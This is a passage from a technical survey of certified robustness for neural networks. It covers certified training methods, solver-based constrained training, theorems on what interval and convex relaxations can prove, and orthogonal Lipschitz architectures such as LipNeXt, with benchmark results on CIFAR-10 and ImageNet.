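De Palma also points to Gaussian loss smoothing, a recent attempt to make tight bounds usable throughout training. It averages the loss over small random changes to the weights, which turns sudden jumps in the loss into slopes that gradient descent can follow. The method was motivated by the idea that training with tighter bounds may let networks represent more functions while remaining verifiable.

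### An accurate teacher and a verifiable student

De Palma's main experiment tries to recover some of the accuracy that certified training loses. It first trains a teacher network with adversarial training alone. A student with the same seven-layer architecture then trains with the CC-IBP loss, plus a term that pulls its internal features towards the teacher's. The features are the numbers that enter the last layer, and the extra term is proportional to

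Σ_i max{(l_i − t_i)², (u_i − t_i)²}.

Here t_i is the teacher's i-th feature on the original image, and l_i and u_i are the ends of a range for the student's i-th feature. The range mixes the student's feature on the attacked image with its IBP bounds, using the same α as the classification loss. The loss penalises the student for the end of the range that is farther from t_i.

| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy, first 500 images |
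|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| | Student | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| | Student | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), 1/255 | Teacher | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| | Student | 43.8% | 32.3% | 32.6% |
| ImageNet64 (1,000 classes), 1/255 | Teacher | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| | Student | 28.2% | 17.9% | 5.6% |

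The verifier used branch and bound with a limit of 600 seconds per image. Because the teachers take so long to verify, De Palma compared certified accuracy on only the first 500 test images, while the other columns cover the whole test set. This is why the TinyImageNet student's certified accuracy can be higher than its accuracy under attack, which would be impossible on the same images. On ImageNet64, the first 500 images are not typical, since the student's certified accuracy on the full test set is 14.0%. The CIFAR-10 figures are more reliable, because the student's results on the full set are within 0.3 points of those in the table.

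The teacher's verified accuracy is only 1.2%, but at radius 2/255 it classified 73.3% of images correctly even under a strong set of attacks. For about 72% of images, then, there is neither a successful attack nor a proof. The teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%, while the student's lies between about 64% and 71%.

The teacher may be more robust than the student. At radius 8/255, the attacks left the student with 36.8% accuracy on the full test set, and the verifier certified 35.5%, so the attacks missed failures on at most 1.3% of the test images. If they were equally reliable against the teacher, its true robust accuracy would be about 40%, higher than the student's. But attacks that work well on an easily verified network may miss more failures on one that is hard to verify, and only a proof could establish which network is more robust.

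The student was easier to verify than the teacher, but its standard accuracy was 6.7 points lower at radius 2/255 and 23 points lower at 8/255. The architecture alone cannot explain this loss, since both networks share it. The experiment does not show whether other weights could match the teacher's accuracy and still be easy to verify.

Learning from the teacher recovered only a small part of the loss. At radius 2/255, it raised average standard accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, compared with the same training without a teacher. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by about one point and certified accuracy did not clearly change. The teacher's robustness mattered, since a student of an ordinarily trained teacher had almost the same standard accuracy at 2/255 but its certified accuracy fell to 62.5%. A teacher with a different and more accurate architecture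 gave no further benefit on TinyImageNet.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Comparing methods by a single result each can be misleading, because every method has settings that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared trade-off curves. A setting belongs on a method's curve if no other setting is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

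On SABR's curve for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, moving from 83.1% standard and 60.0% certified accuracy to 82.0% and 64.1% gains about four points of certified accuracy and loses about one point of standard accuracy. Moving on to 79.9% and 64.5% loses another two points of standard accuracy and gains only 0.4 points of certified accuracy. Tuning for certified accuracy alone would select the last setting and make SABR seem less accurate than it needs to be.

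To find the curves, Kaulen and colleagues ran an automatic search of 300 training runs for each method and test, adjusting the learning rate, training schedule, attack and mixing weights together. The search ranked networks using bounds that are quick to compute, and only the most promising went on to complete verification. The table compares results from earlier papers with points on the new curves. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy.

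| Method | 2/255, earlier | 2/255, re-tuned | 8/255, earlier | 8/255, re-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 71.4 / 55.5 | 48.9 / 35.0 | 52.6 / 35.1 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.5 / 54.0 | 76.8 / 59.9 | 46.3 / 33.4 | 55.1 / 33.8 |
| SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 82.0 / 64.1 | 52.4 / 35.1 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 80.0 / 64.0 | 53.4 / 35.4 | 55.3 / 34.5 |

The older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, gained the most at radius 2/255, so earlier comparisons had exaggerated the newer methods' advantage. One reason is that later researchers had dropped the ordinary loss on unmodified images when training with the older methods, and restoring it helped considerably. The newer methods still clearly lead at this radius.

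At a radius of 8/255, the lead almost disappears. All four methods contribute points to the combined curve, and the older ones are best when standard accuracy matters more. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled since IBP training began. In De Palma's comparison, SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast its output can change, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255, 40.4%.

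How much certified training reduces accuracy also depends on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain IBP training still achieves 98.5% standard and 94.0% certified accuracy, and none of the newer methods does noticeably better.

Careful tuning can help about as much as De Palma's teacher. At radius 2/255, the student has 81.6% standard and 64.6% certified accuracy on the full test set, while the re-tuned SABR network has 82.0% and 64.1% without a teacher. The studies used different software and time limits, so differences of half a point mean little. The teacher did help when everything else stayed the same.

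Both studies chose their main settings using the test images, as is common in this field. This inflates the estimate of how many new images the network could classify correctly and with a certificate, though the certificates themselves remain valid. Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search using a fifth of the training images for tuning and kept the test images for the final evaluation. At radius 2/255, every resulting curve was worse than its test-tuned counterpart, and at 8/255 almost all were. Some of the difference may arise because setting images aside can leave fewer for training.

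The search also takes a lot of computing time, though much of the verification time was unnecessary. For MTL-IBP at radius 2/255, verification took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image and 208 hours with a limit of 100 seconds. The shorter limit certified slightly fewer images but identified nearly the same settings as the best. Kaulen and colleagues therefore want researchers to aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than keep raising time limits to certify a few more images.

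De Palma acknowledges that branch and bound is too slow to check each input as it arrives in a real-time system. A network trained to have tight IBP bounds could be checked in real time, because one IBP pass takes only about twice as much computation as running the network. The accuracy gained by mixing in attacks may be of little use to an engineer who needs a stability certificate for every new input.

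Engineers often compress a network before deployment, which changes its weights and invalidates its certificates. Xu and Singh account for this during training by averaging the loss over the full network and several compressed versions. Rounding weights to multiples of q moves each weight by at most q/2, so their method trains against the most damaging weight changes within such a limit. The compressed network must still be verified separately.

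### Putting a solver in the training loop

Certified training makes a proof more likely, but some test images always remain uncertified. For constraints that must hold everywhere, researchers have tried building an exact solver into training, so that training returns only networks that satisfy the constraints.

Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023), in *DeepSaDe*, use a solver to set the weights of the last layer. Each training step has three parts:

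1. IBP computes the range of every number that can enter the last layer.
2. The algorithm looks for last-layer weights that satisfy the constraint at every point within those ranges. It first tries a few ordinary gradient updates. If none works, a solver searches for permitted weights that also fit as many of the current examples as possible.
3. Gradient descent updates the earlier layers.

The third part can break the guarantee, so the algorithm saves candidate networks before that part runs. If the constraint involves a particular input, such as a person's income, a direct connection carries that input to the last layer.

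The guarantee can exclude good networks because it relies on IBP ranges. Suppose the output must be at most 1 and the network has the same hidden neurons as N: ReLU(x + 1), with range [0, 2], and ReLU(x), with range [0, 1]. The solver has to reject N's last layer because the IBP upper bound on the output would be 2. The best last layer it can accept computes x/3 + 2/3, which differs from N by up to 1/3. To remove this error, gradient descent would have to change the hidden layer, for example by learning the neuron ReLU(−x).

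In one test, the network predicted five household expenses. Their sum could not exceed the household's income, and spending on going out could not exceed 5% of it. A network trained with a penalty satisfied both constraints on 93.5% of the examples, but for 97% of the examples a verifier found a nearby input that led to a violation. DeepSaDe's network had no violations. Its mean squared error was 38.4, compared with 30.5 for the penalty-trained network, and training took 28 hours instead of four minutes.

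The loss of accuracy varied widely between tasks. For loan decisions with one simple rule, DeepSaDe was as accurate as the penalty methods, at about 80%. Given four handwritten digits and a constraint on the sum of the labels, it labeled all four correctly 6.6% of the time, compared with 23.9% for an unconstrained network. On a task that required a consistent ranking of four kinds of sushi, it predicted the full ranking correctly 11.1% of the time. A network trained with a penalty heavy enough to remove all violations from the test set was correct 4.1% of the time.

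These networks had three hidden layers of no more than 50 neurons each, and training took 10 to 500 times as long as with the alternatives. The guarantee covers only a box of inputs, which Goyal and colleagues suggest setting from the smallest and largest values in the training data. It would not cover an applicant with a higher income than anyone in that data.

Counterexample-guided synthesis trains the network as usual, then runs a complete verifier on it. If the verifier finds a violation, the algorithm corrects the output, adds the corrected example to the training data and trains again. For the spiked network N + S, the verifier might return x = 0.5001, where the output is 2. The nearest permitted output is 1, so the algorithm adds the example (0.5001, 1), along with some permitted points nearby. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no violation remains.

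Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, applied this to a household robot that scores how suitable eight actions are. One constraint required mopping the floor to score lowest whenever a child was within 0.6 metres. The largest network had ten hidden layers of ten neurons each, a third as many neurons as a single ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network. The fastest run took two rounds and 43 seconds, while the slowest took 136 rounds and more than 14 hours.

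The loop may never finish, because each correction removes one violation and retraining can create others. Zavatteri and colleagues argue from learning theory that the loop should stop with high probability. However, such results usually guarantee a low error rate, whereas the loop stops only when no violations remain. Zavatteri and colleagues say the main bottleneck is the number of rounds, since every round repeats training and verification. They suggest adding a penalty to the training objective so that each new network starts closer to satisfying the constraint.

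## What easily verified networks cannot represent

Certified training lowers accuracy, possibly because networks with tight, quickly computed bounds cannot represent good enough classifiers. If so, better training cannot recover the lost accuracy. Theorems show that every continuous function can be closely approximated by a network with nearly exact bounds, but that for some very simple functions, no network has exact bounds.

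### Nearly exact bounds are always possible

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proves a version of the universal approximation theorem for interval bound propagation (IBP). For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set, and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a single ReLU network that works for every box of inputs in the set. On each box, IBP applied to this network returns a range whose ends lie within δ of the minimum and maximum of f. A box can be a single point, so the network also approximates f in the ordinary sense.

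The construction needs functions that rise from 0 to 1 and are flat on either side. N(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) is one such function, but the subtraction loosens its interval bounds. The nested form ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) equals N(x) for every x and uses x only once, so IBP gives its exact range on every interval.

Baader and colleagues cut f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. Each slice records how far f(x) has risen through it, from empty to full, and the slices add up to f. A subnetwork approximates each slice and clips its output, so that IBP never returns a range wider than "empty to full". On a box where f ranges from l to u, the slices well below l are exactly full and those well above u are exactly empty. For slices well inside that range, f passes through the whole slice, so "empty to full" is correct. Only the slices next to l and u can add error, at most two at each end, so each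 end of the computed range is wrong by at most δ.

These networks are enormous. Each subnetwork contains detectors that output 1 inside a particular box on a grid and 0 a short distance outside it. It needs detectors for larger boxes made of many cells as well as for single cells, because when an input box spans several cells, the IBP bounds include the case where all of those cells' detectors are 0 at once. Suppose f ranges from 0 to 1 and never changes by more than the largest change in any input, and δ is 0.1. The grid then has 20 cells per side, so each input has 210 possible intervals. With ten inputs there are 210¹⁰, or about 1.7 × 10²³, boxes, and a slice may need detectors for a large share of them. For a 28 by 28 image there are about 10¹⁸²⁰ boxes.

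*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most common activations, including the smooth sigmoid and tanh. It also gives a smaller detector, which uses 4m + 2 ReLUs for m inputs, compared with 10m − 3 for the original by the paper's count. The number of boxes still grows exponentially with m.

Wang and colleagues also showed that no fast method can build easily verified networks in general, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. Suppose a program could quickly convert any network with outputs between 0 and 1 into one whose interval bounds match the original's true range to within some δ below 1/2. A single IBP pass on the new network would then give the original's maximum to within δ. This would be enough to solve 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, because they encode each 3-SAT instance as a network whose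 maximum is above 1/2 + δ if a solution exists and at most 1/2 − δ otherwise. The result only rules out a fast converter that works on every network, so training might still find easily verified networks for the functions people care about.

### Three points that defeat interval bounds

Mirman and colleagues proved an apparently contradictory result for a dataset of three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, where the network's output should be negative, positive and negative. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can keep the right sign within any radius below 1 of each point. No ReLU network of any size allows IBP to prove this for every radius below 1.

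The output of such a network must be 0 at −1 and at 1, where it changes sign. In the simplest case, the network adds an increasing function g to a decreasing function h to make the hill between those points. On the interval from −r to r, the IBP lower bound is g(−r) + h(r), which combines g at the left end with h at the right end, although no single input produces both values. At r = 1 this bound equals h(1) − h(−1), because g(−1) + h(−1) = 0. Since h decreases, the bound is negative, and by continuity it is already negative at some radius slightly below 1. The full proof shows that for every ReLU network that gives the same output at two points, IBP includes that output in the range it computes for some interval strictly between them.

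For any fixed radius below 1, however, a small network is enough. With N in its nested form, take

F(x) = 2N(5(x + 0.9)) − 2N(5(x − 1.1)) − 1.

F rises from −1 to 1 between −1.1 and −0.9, and falls back between 0.9 and 1.1. Within 0.9 of each of the three points, both copies of N are constant, so IBP returns exactly −1, 1 and −1. At radius 0.95 the proof for the middle point fails because the IBP lower bound is 0, although the true minimum is 0.5. Making the slopes ten times as steep raises the radius at which the proof fails to 0.995. Steeper slopes bring this radius closer to 1, but it stays below 1 for any finite slope.

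The two theorems are consistent because approximation to within δ can prove the sign of an output only where the target is more than δ away from 0. When Wang and colleagues apply their theorem to robust classifiers, they assume that the target stays away from its decision boundary throughout the regions to be certified. If there are gaps between the regions, some δ is small enough to prove the sign in all of them. In the three-point problem, the regions come arbitrarily close to touching and the target has to pass through 0 where they meet, so no δ is small enough.

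### One hidden layer is not enough

Ordinary universal approximation needs only one hidden layer, but provable robustness can need more. Mirman and colleagues place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, and require outputs that alternate between exactly −1 and 1. They prove that once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, no network with one hidden layer lets IBP certify a radius of α around every point. For α = 0.5 that is 9 points, even though the intervals to be certified cover only half the space between neighbouring points. For α = 0.1 it is 25.

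The obvious zigzag network shows how the imprecision accumulates:

−1 + ReLU(x − 2) − 2 ReLU(x − 4) + 2 ReLU(x − 6) − …

Each new neuron reverses the slope and then stays active for all larger x. The slopes of the active neurons largely cancel in the true output, but IBP adds up their magnitudes. For inputs within 0.5 of the third point (x = 6), the true outputs lie in [−1, −0.5], while IBP returns [−2.5, 1.5]. Around the ninth point, the true range is the same, but IBP returns [−8.5, 7.5].

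A better design can point some neurons to the left, so that imprecision builds up at both ends instead of one. Mirman and colleagues show that the sizes of the active slopes still add up to more than 2/α at one end or the other. For α = 0.5, the total is more than 4, so the IBP range extends more than 1 either side of its midpoint. This is too wide to establish the sign of an output of size 1. The full proof also covers outputs that are larger beside the point than at it.

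A second hidden layer removes the problem because it can clip values. Eight nested copies of N, one in each gap, classify the nine points with 16 ReLUs. Every copy is constant near every point, so no imprecision accumulates. One-hidden-layer networks can also classify any such dataset robustly, but IBP cannot prove that they do.

### Tighter bounds and the maximum of two numbers

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies whether tighter bounds remove these limits. Its standard is stricter than approximation because a network must compute the function exactly and have exact bounds on every box. The table shows which continuous piecewise linear functions have such a network.

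| Type of bound | All monotone functions of one input | All convex functions of one input | All functions of one input | max(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Yes | No | No | No |
| Linear bounds with one fixed lower slope | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023 | No |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open in 2023 | No |
| Multi-neuron | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The triangle relaxation is the tightest convex description of a single ReLU. It keeps both lower lines, 0 and z, and the sloping upper line, whereas ordinary linear bounds keep only one lower line. The upper line helps with convex functions. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and on [−1, 1] IBP returns [0, 2]. But the two upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1, the true maximum.

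The triangle relaxation also increases the number of acceptable networks that training can find. For example, a network can represent a convex function with ten bends and a flat section by using one ReLU per bend. Each ReLU can open to the left or to the right, which gives 1,024 combinations. All of them have exact bounds under the triangle relaxation, but only one does with a fixed lower slope of 0.

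With two inputs the advantage disappears. A network can compute the larger of two numbers as y + ReLU(x − y). When both inputs range from 0 to 1, the triangle's upper line gives a bound of y + (x − y + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, though the true maximum is 1. Baader and colleagues prove that every ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has this kind of error. Every such network has a point on the line x = y near which each neuron either never switches or switches exactly on that line. Near that point, the network's bounds are no tighter than those of a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(x − y), which has the same error. The failure is surprising because the range of max(x, y) on a box is trivial to compute by hand from two opposite corners.

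The impossibility depends on requiring exact bounds on every box. For one chosen box, clipping is enough. The network 1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y)) also computes max(x, y) on the unit square, and even IBP returns exactly [0, 1] there. On the smaller square from 0 to 0.5, IBP still returns [0, 1], although the true range is [0, 0.5]. If an error of δ is acceptable, the approximation theorem supplies a network that meets that tolerance on every box. The impossibility therefore affects only constraints that the function satisfies with no margin or very little.

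### A barrier for every convex relaxation

Multi-neuron relaxations describe several neurons jointly, which is how they get max(x, y) right. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove that these relaxations can also fail on some networks, with arbitrarily large error, however much computation they use. They call this limit the universal convex barrier, and have checked the proofs in Lean.

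Their proof can use the two neurons of N. As x goes from −1 to 1, the values u = ReLU(x + 1) and v = ReLU(x) trace a bent path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). A convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a convex relaxation has to include the whole triangle with these corners. The triangle contains (1, 0.5), which no input produces. Now let the later layers compute

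|u − 1| + |v − 0.5|.

The true minimum is 0.5, but the expression is 0 at (1, 0.5), so a relaxation that treats the layers one at a time cannot give a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the output by 2,000 raises the error from 0.5 to 1,000.

Relaxing several layers together would exclude the impossible point. But Mao and colleagues can separate the two parts of the network with layers that only copy their inputs. This defeats any relaxation that covers at most a fixed share of the layers at once, even 99%. Only a relaxation of the whole network is always exact, and computing it is as hard as the original problem. The barrier also applies to networks with sigmoid and tanh activations.

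Splitting the input restores completeness. In the example, one split at x = 0 is enough, because each half of the path is straight and the relaxation no longer fills in a triangle. Mao and colleagues prove that splitting with the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more pieces than splitting with single-neuron bounds, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. That comparison assumes the single-neuron method keeps splitting until every neuron is stable, but practical verifiers stop once the bound is tight enough to settle the constraint. Multi-neuron bounds also take much longer to compute for each piece, so a proof with fewer pieces may not be faster.

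In principle, rewriting the network can also make the bounds exact. Mao and colleagues add layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum on the chosen input set, which leaves the function unchanged there. But adding these layers requires already knowing the minimum and maximum, which the verifier is supposed to find. Mao and colleagues say single-neuron bounds cannot achieve this, citing max(x, y). The comparison is uneven, since clipping makes even IBP exact on one chosen input set, as it did on the unit square, while the theorem about max(x, y) requires exact bounds on every box. Multi-neuron bounds do have an advantage for max(x, y) itself.

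### How much of the accuracy gap this explains

Mirman and colleagues offer their theorems to explain why provably robust networks have low accuracy. For image classifiers, the three-point theorem is a weak explanation because it needs regions that nearly touch. At a radius of 8/255, the regions around two CIFAR-10 photographs touch only if the photographs differ by at most 16 brightness levels in each of their 3,072 colour values, which is rare for different photographs.

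If no two regions with different labels touch, IBP could certify a network of about 600 million ReLUs on every training photograph. The network would use one of Wang and colleagues' detectors, with 12,290 ReLUs, for each of the 50,000 photographs. It would be useless on new photographs because it would only have memorised the old ones. Since such a network exists, the difficulty lies in finding one of practical size that also works on new photographs. None of these theorems gives a minimum size for such a network, so they leave open how much accuracy a fixed architecture must lose.

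The theorems also apply only to the bounds themselves. They don't limit certificates from branch and bound, which many of the best certified accuracies rely on. For networks verified this way, loose bounds affect the result mainly through the training loss and by making the verifier more likely to run out of time.

Several findings suggest that the main problem is optimisation instead. IBP has usually produced the best results, even though it has exact bounds for the fewest functions, apparently because its loss is easier to optimise. If the main problem were that too few functions have tight bounds, training with tighter bounds should have helped most. Kaulen and colleagues also closed part of the gap just by tuning existing methods more carefully.

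Mirman and colleagues tested more directly whether removing this limit on what networks can represent would help. Their impossibility proof fails for activations that both fall and rise, such as the absolute value. The function 1 − |x| classifies the three points correctly, and IBP can prove the classification robust for every radius below 1 if it treats |x| as a single operation. In preliminary experiments, replacing ReLU with such activations made networks no easier to train or to prove robust.

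On this evidence, the impossibility theorems explain little of the measured gap. Optimisation explains a substantial part, but no experiment has separated its effect from those of limited network size and training data. Training with multi-neuron bounds would be informative because they are exact for functions such as max(x, y), for which no single-neuron method is exact. Mao and colleagues note that researchers already use these bounds to verify trained networks but have not yet used them in training.

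## Building bounded sensitivity and monotonicity into the architecture

Certified training needs a separate proof for each new input and leaves some inputs without one. Restriction instead builds the constraint into the architecture. Researchers have developed such architectures particularly for limits on how fast the output can change and for monotonicity.

### What a known Lipschitz constant proves

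The output of an L-Lipschitz network changes by at most L times the change in its input. Both changes are measured by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate.

Knowing L makes ordinary tests far more informative. The spike in N + S has a slope of 10,000, so no 1-Lipschitz network can contain it. Suppose the output of a 1-Lipschitz network is at most 1 in each of the 2,001 tests that missed the spike, at every multiple of 0.001 from −1 to 1. No point in the interval is more than 0.0005 from a test, so the output is at most 1.0005 everywhere in the interval. As with any grid, this is practical only for networks with few inputs.

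For a classifier, one evaluation is enough to certify a neighbourhood. Let m be the margin, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. An attacker has to close this gap. The smallest change in the scores that does so lowers the first by m/2 and raises the second by m/2, which moves the output a distance of √(m²/4 + m²/4) = m/√2. An input change of length r moves the output by at most Lr, so the class cannot change while r is below

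m/(L√2).

With a margin of 0.6 and L = 1, the certified radius is about 0.42. If the engineer can prove only that L is at most 2, the certified radius falls to 0.21. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not change the radius, because it multiplies both the margin and L by ten.

A large margin doesn't certify robustness without a bound on the Lipschitz constant L. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 photograph for two networks. The ordinary network has a margin of 10.2, but it falls to zero after a change to the image of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of about 0.34, which is enough to certify its prediction within a radius of 0.24.

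### Bounding a whole network

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. ReLU has a constant of 1. The constant of a linear layer Wz + b is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

For N(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), the first layer turns a change d in x into the pair (d, d), which is √2 times as long, so its spectral norm is √2. The second layer subtracts one number from the other, and its spectral norm is also √2. The product of the norms, 2, is an upper bound on the slope of N, but the steepest slope is 1. The bound is loose because the first layer produces changes along (1, 1), while the second stretches changes along (1, −1) the most and sends (1, 1) to zero. Writing the same function as ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) gives a product of exactly 1.

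*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks. Semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices, gives tighter bounds by analysing the layers together. For N, it gives exactly 1. However, its running time grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so ten times as many neurons take about a thousand times as long.

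Most Lipschitz architectures bound the network's Lipschitz constant L by the product of the layers' constants and choose layers that make this bound tight. Their weight matrices are orthogonal (WᵀW = I), so they only rotate or reflect vectors and preserve their lengths. Requiring only that no layer increases the distance between two inputs would also give L ≤ 1, but the layers could then shrink the signal. If each of 32 layers shrank it by 10%, about 3% of the signal would remain, and the margins would be too small to certify much.

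### Keeping the weights orthogonal

Engineers can push a weight matrix W toward orthogonality by adding a penalty on the entries of WᵀW − I to the training objective. For a single weight w, a gradient step on this penalty with a suitable step size is w ← w + w(1 − w²)/2, and repeated steps take 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. Repeating the step until it converges after every training update takes too much computation, so in practice the weights are only nearly orthogonal. If each of 32 layers stretches lengths by 1%, the whole network can stretch them by 37%. The penalty therefore does not fully enforce the constraint, although the engineer can still bound the norms of the finished weights and use the product of those bounds as the sensitivity bound L.

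A second method, parameterisation, computes an orthogonal W from unrestricted numbers θ, for example as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. If θ is a 2 by 2 matrix with a in the upper right corner and b in the lower left, the result is a rotation by the angle b − a. Every θ gives a rotation, so gradient descent can change θ freely. Training must compute the exponential and its gradient in every layer at every step, but for fully connected layers the trained network can store W.

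In manifold optimisation, the training algorithm moves W itself along the set of orthogonal matrices. It removes the part of the gradient that would move W off the set, then multiplies W by a small rotation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses this method for networks with up to two billion parameters. To save time, it replaces small rotations with I + A + A²/2, where A is the antisymmetric matrix that generates the rotation. In two dimensions, this approximation stretches lengths by a factor of √(1 + t⁴/4) for a rotation by angle t. The excess is about two parts in ten million at the largest step where the approximation is used. It accumulates because it is always positive, so *LipNeXt* replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

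Mistakes in computing L can invalidate the certificates. Many programs estimate the spectral norm with the power method, which repeatedly applies W and Wᵀ to a vector and measures how much W stretches it. For a matrix that stretches one axis by 2 and leaves the other unchanged, starting from the diagonal gives estimates of 1.58, then 1.96, approaching 2 from below. Stopping at the first estimate would make every certified radius 26% too large. Gram iteration avoids this problem by bounding the norm from above. Brau and colleagues describe a formal analysis that found exploitable errors in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier declared 98.42% of MNIST test images robust within a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. They also warn that LipNeXt's constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, because the network trains in a 16-bit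 number format.

### LipNeXt on ImageNet

Image networks usually mix neighbouring pixels by convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it. This can destroy information. For example, averaging each value with its neighbour turns the pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrapped image edges preserves lengths only if it shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, in four directions, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. On CIFAR-10, removing the shifts lowered certified accuracy from 73.2% to 53.6%, and shifting every channel lowered it to 67.4%.

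The table compares LipNeXt with two earlier Lipschitz networks on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each cell in the last two columns gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy. Training times are for one machine with eight H100 GPUs.

| Network | Parameters | Added synthetic images | Minutes per pass | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 5.3 | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
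| BRONet | 86 million | No | 10.5 | 49.3 / 37.6 | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | – | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 8.9 | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 17.8 | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii, so no single network achieved all the accuracies in a table row. At the smaller radius, the larger LipNeXt beats the best earlier certified accuracy by only half a percentage point. It has more than 20 times as many parameters as the earlier network, though that network also trained on synthetic images. At radius 1, the gain over LiResNet is 8 points.

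Certified accuracy kept rising as the networks grew. On 400 of the classes at radius 1, widening a 32-layer LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised it from 22.9% to 30.0%, with about 16 times as many parameters. Extra depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 32 layers raised certified accuracy from 22.4% to 26.2%, but going to 128 layers raised it only to 26.8%.

These radii are Euclidean, whereas most tests of certified training let an attacker change every colour value by up to a fixed amount. A Euclidean radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 brightness levels in one colour value, or of about 0.65 levels in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values. A radius of 108/255 covers every change of up to 1.9 levels per value, which is roughly the 2/255 limit used in certified training. A LipNeXt trained with added synthetic images has 92.7% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 55.8%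 certified accuracy at that radius. De Palma's student network, which was much smaller and trained without synthetic images, had 81.6% standard accuracy and 64.6% certified accuracy at 2/255. LipNeXt is far more accurate on unmodified images but has lower certified accuracy, although its certificates also cover larger changes to a few values.

### Certifying in real time

The scores a Lipschitz network computes to make a prediction are also enough to certify it, so every input can be checked as it arrives. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich et al., 2025) applies this to networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene.

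Because an attacker has a single budget for the whole image, the certificate is stronger than checking each pixel separately. Suppose three pixels have certified radii of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1, and the attacker may move the image by 0.1. Each pixel could be vulnerable on its own, but to change several at once the attacker needs a budget whose square is at least the sum of their squared radii. The squared budget is 0.01, which equals the sum for the first two pixels (0.0036 + 0.0064), so at most two of the three can change. For a whole image, the limit is the number of squared radii that can be added, starting from the smallest, without exceeding the squared budget.

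For images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, prediction and certification took about 0.1 seconds. At radius 0.1, the network certified 81.8% of pixels as correct, while randomised smoothing of an unconstrained network certified 83.1% in about 62 seconds. At radius 0.17, smoothing had a clearer advantage, certifying 84.8% of pixels against the network's 77.3%.

Certificates that are fast to compute can still be too weak for the task. Massena and colleagues also trained a network to find polyps in endoscopy images. For attacks within radius 0.1, they could guarantee only that it would miss at most 61% of polyp pixels, including those it misses without an attack.

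### What bounded sensitivity rules out

Ideally, a 1-Lipschitz architecture should be able to approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, but one with orthogonal weights and ReLU activations cannot. Brau and colleagues credit the explanation to a 2019 paper by Anil, Lucas and Grosse. ReLU preserves length only if it sets nothing to zero, so a ReLU network that preserves length everywhere is a linear function.

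The function |x| satisfies the sensitivity constraint because its steepest slope is 1, but a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot represent it if neither layer may increase lengths. For example, if the first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, which preserves length, ReLU keeps |x|/√2 in one coordinate and sets the other to 0, and an output layer with weights (1, 1)/√2 returns only |x|/2. Adding hidden neurons does not help, because the slope changes at all the bends can total at most 1, and |x| needs a change of 2 at zero.

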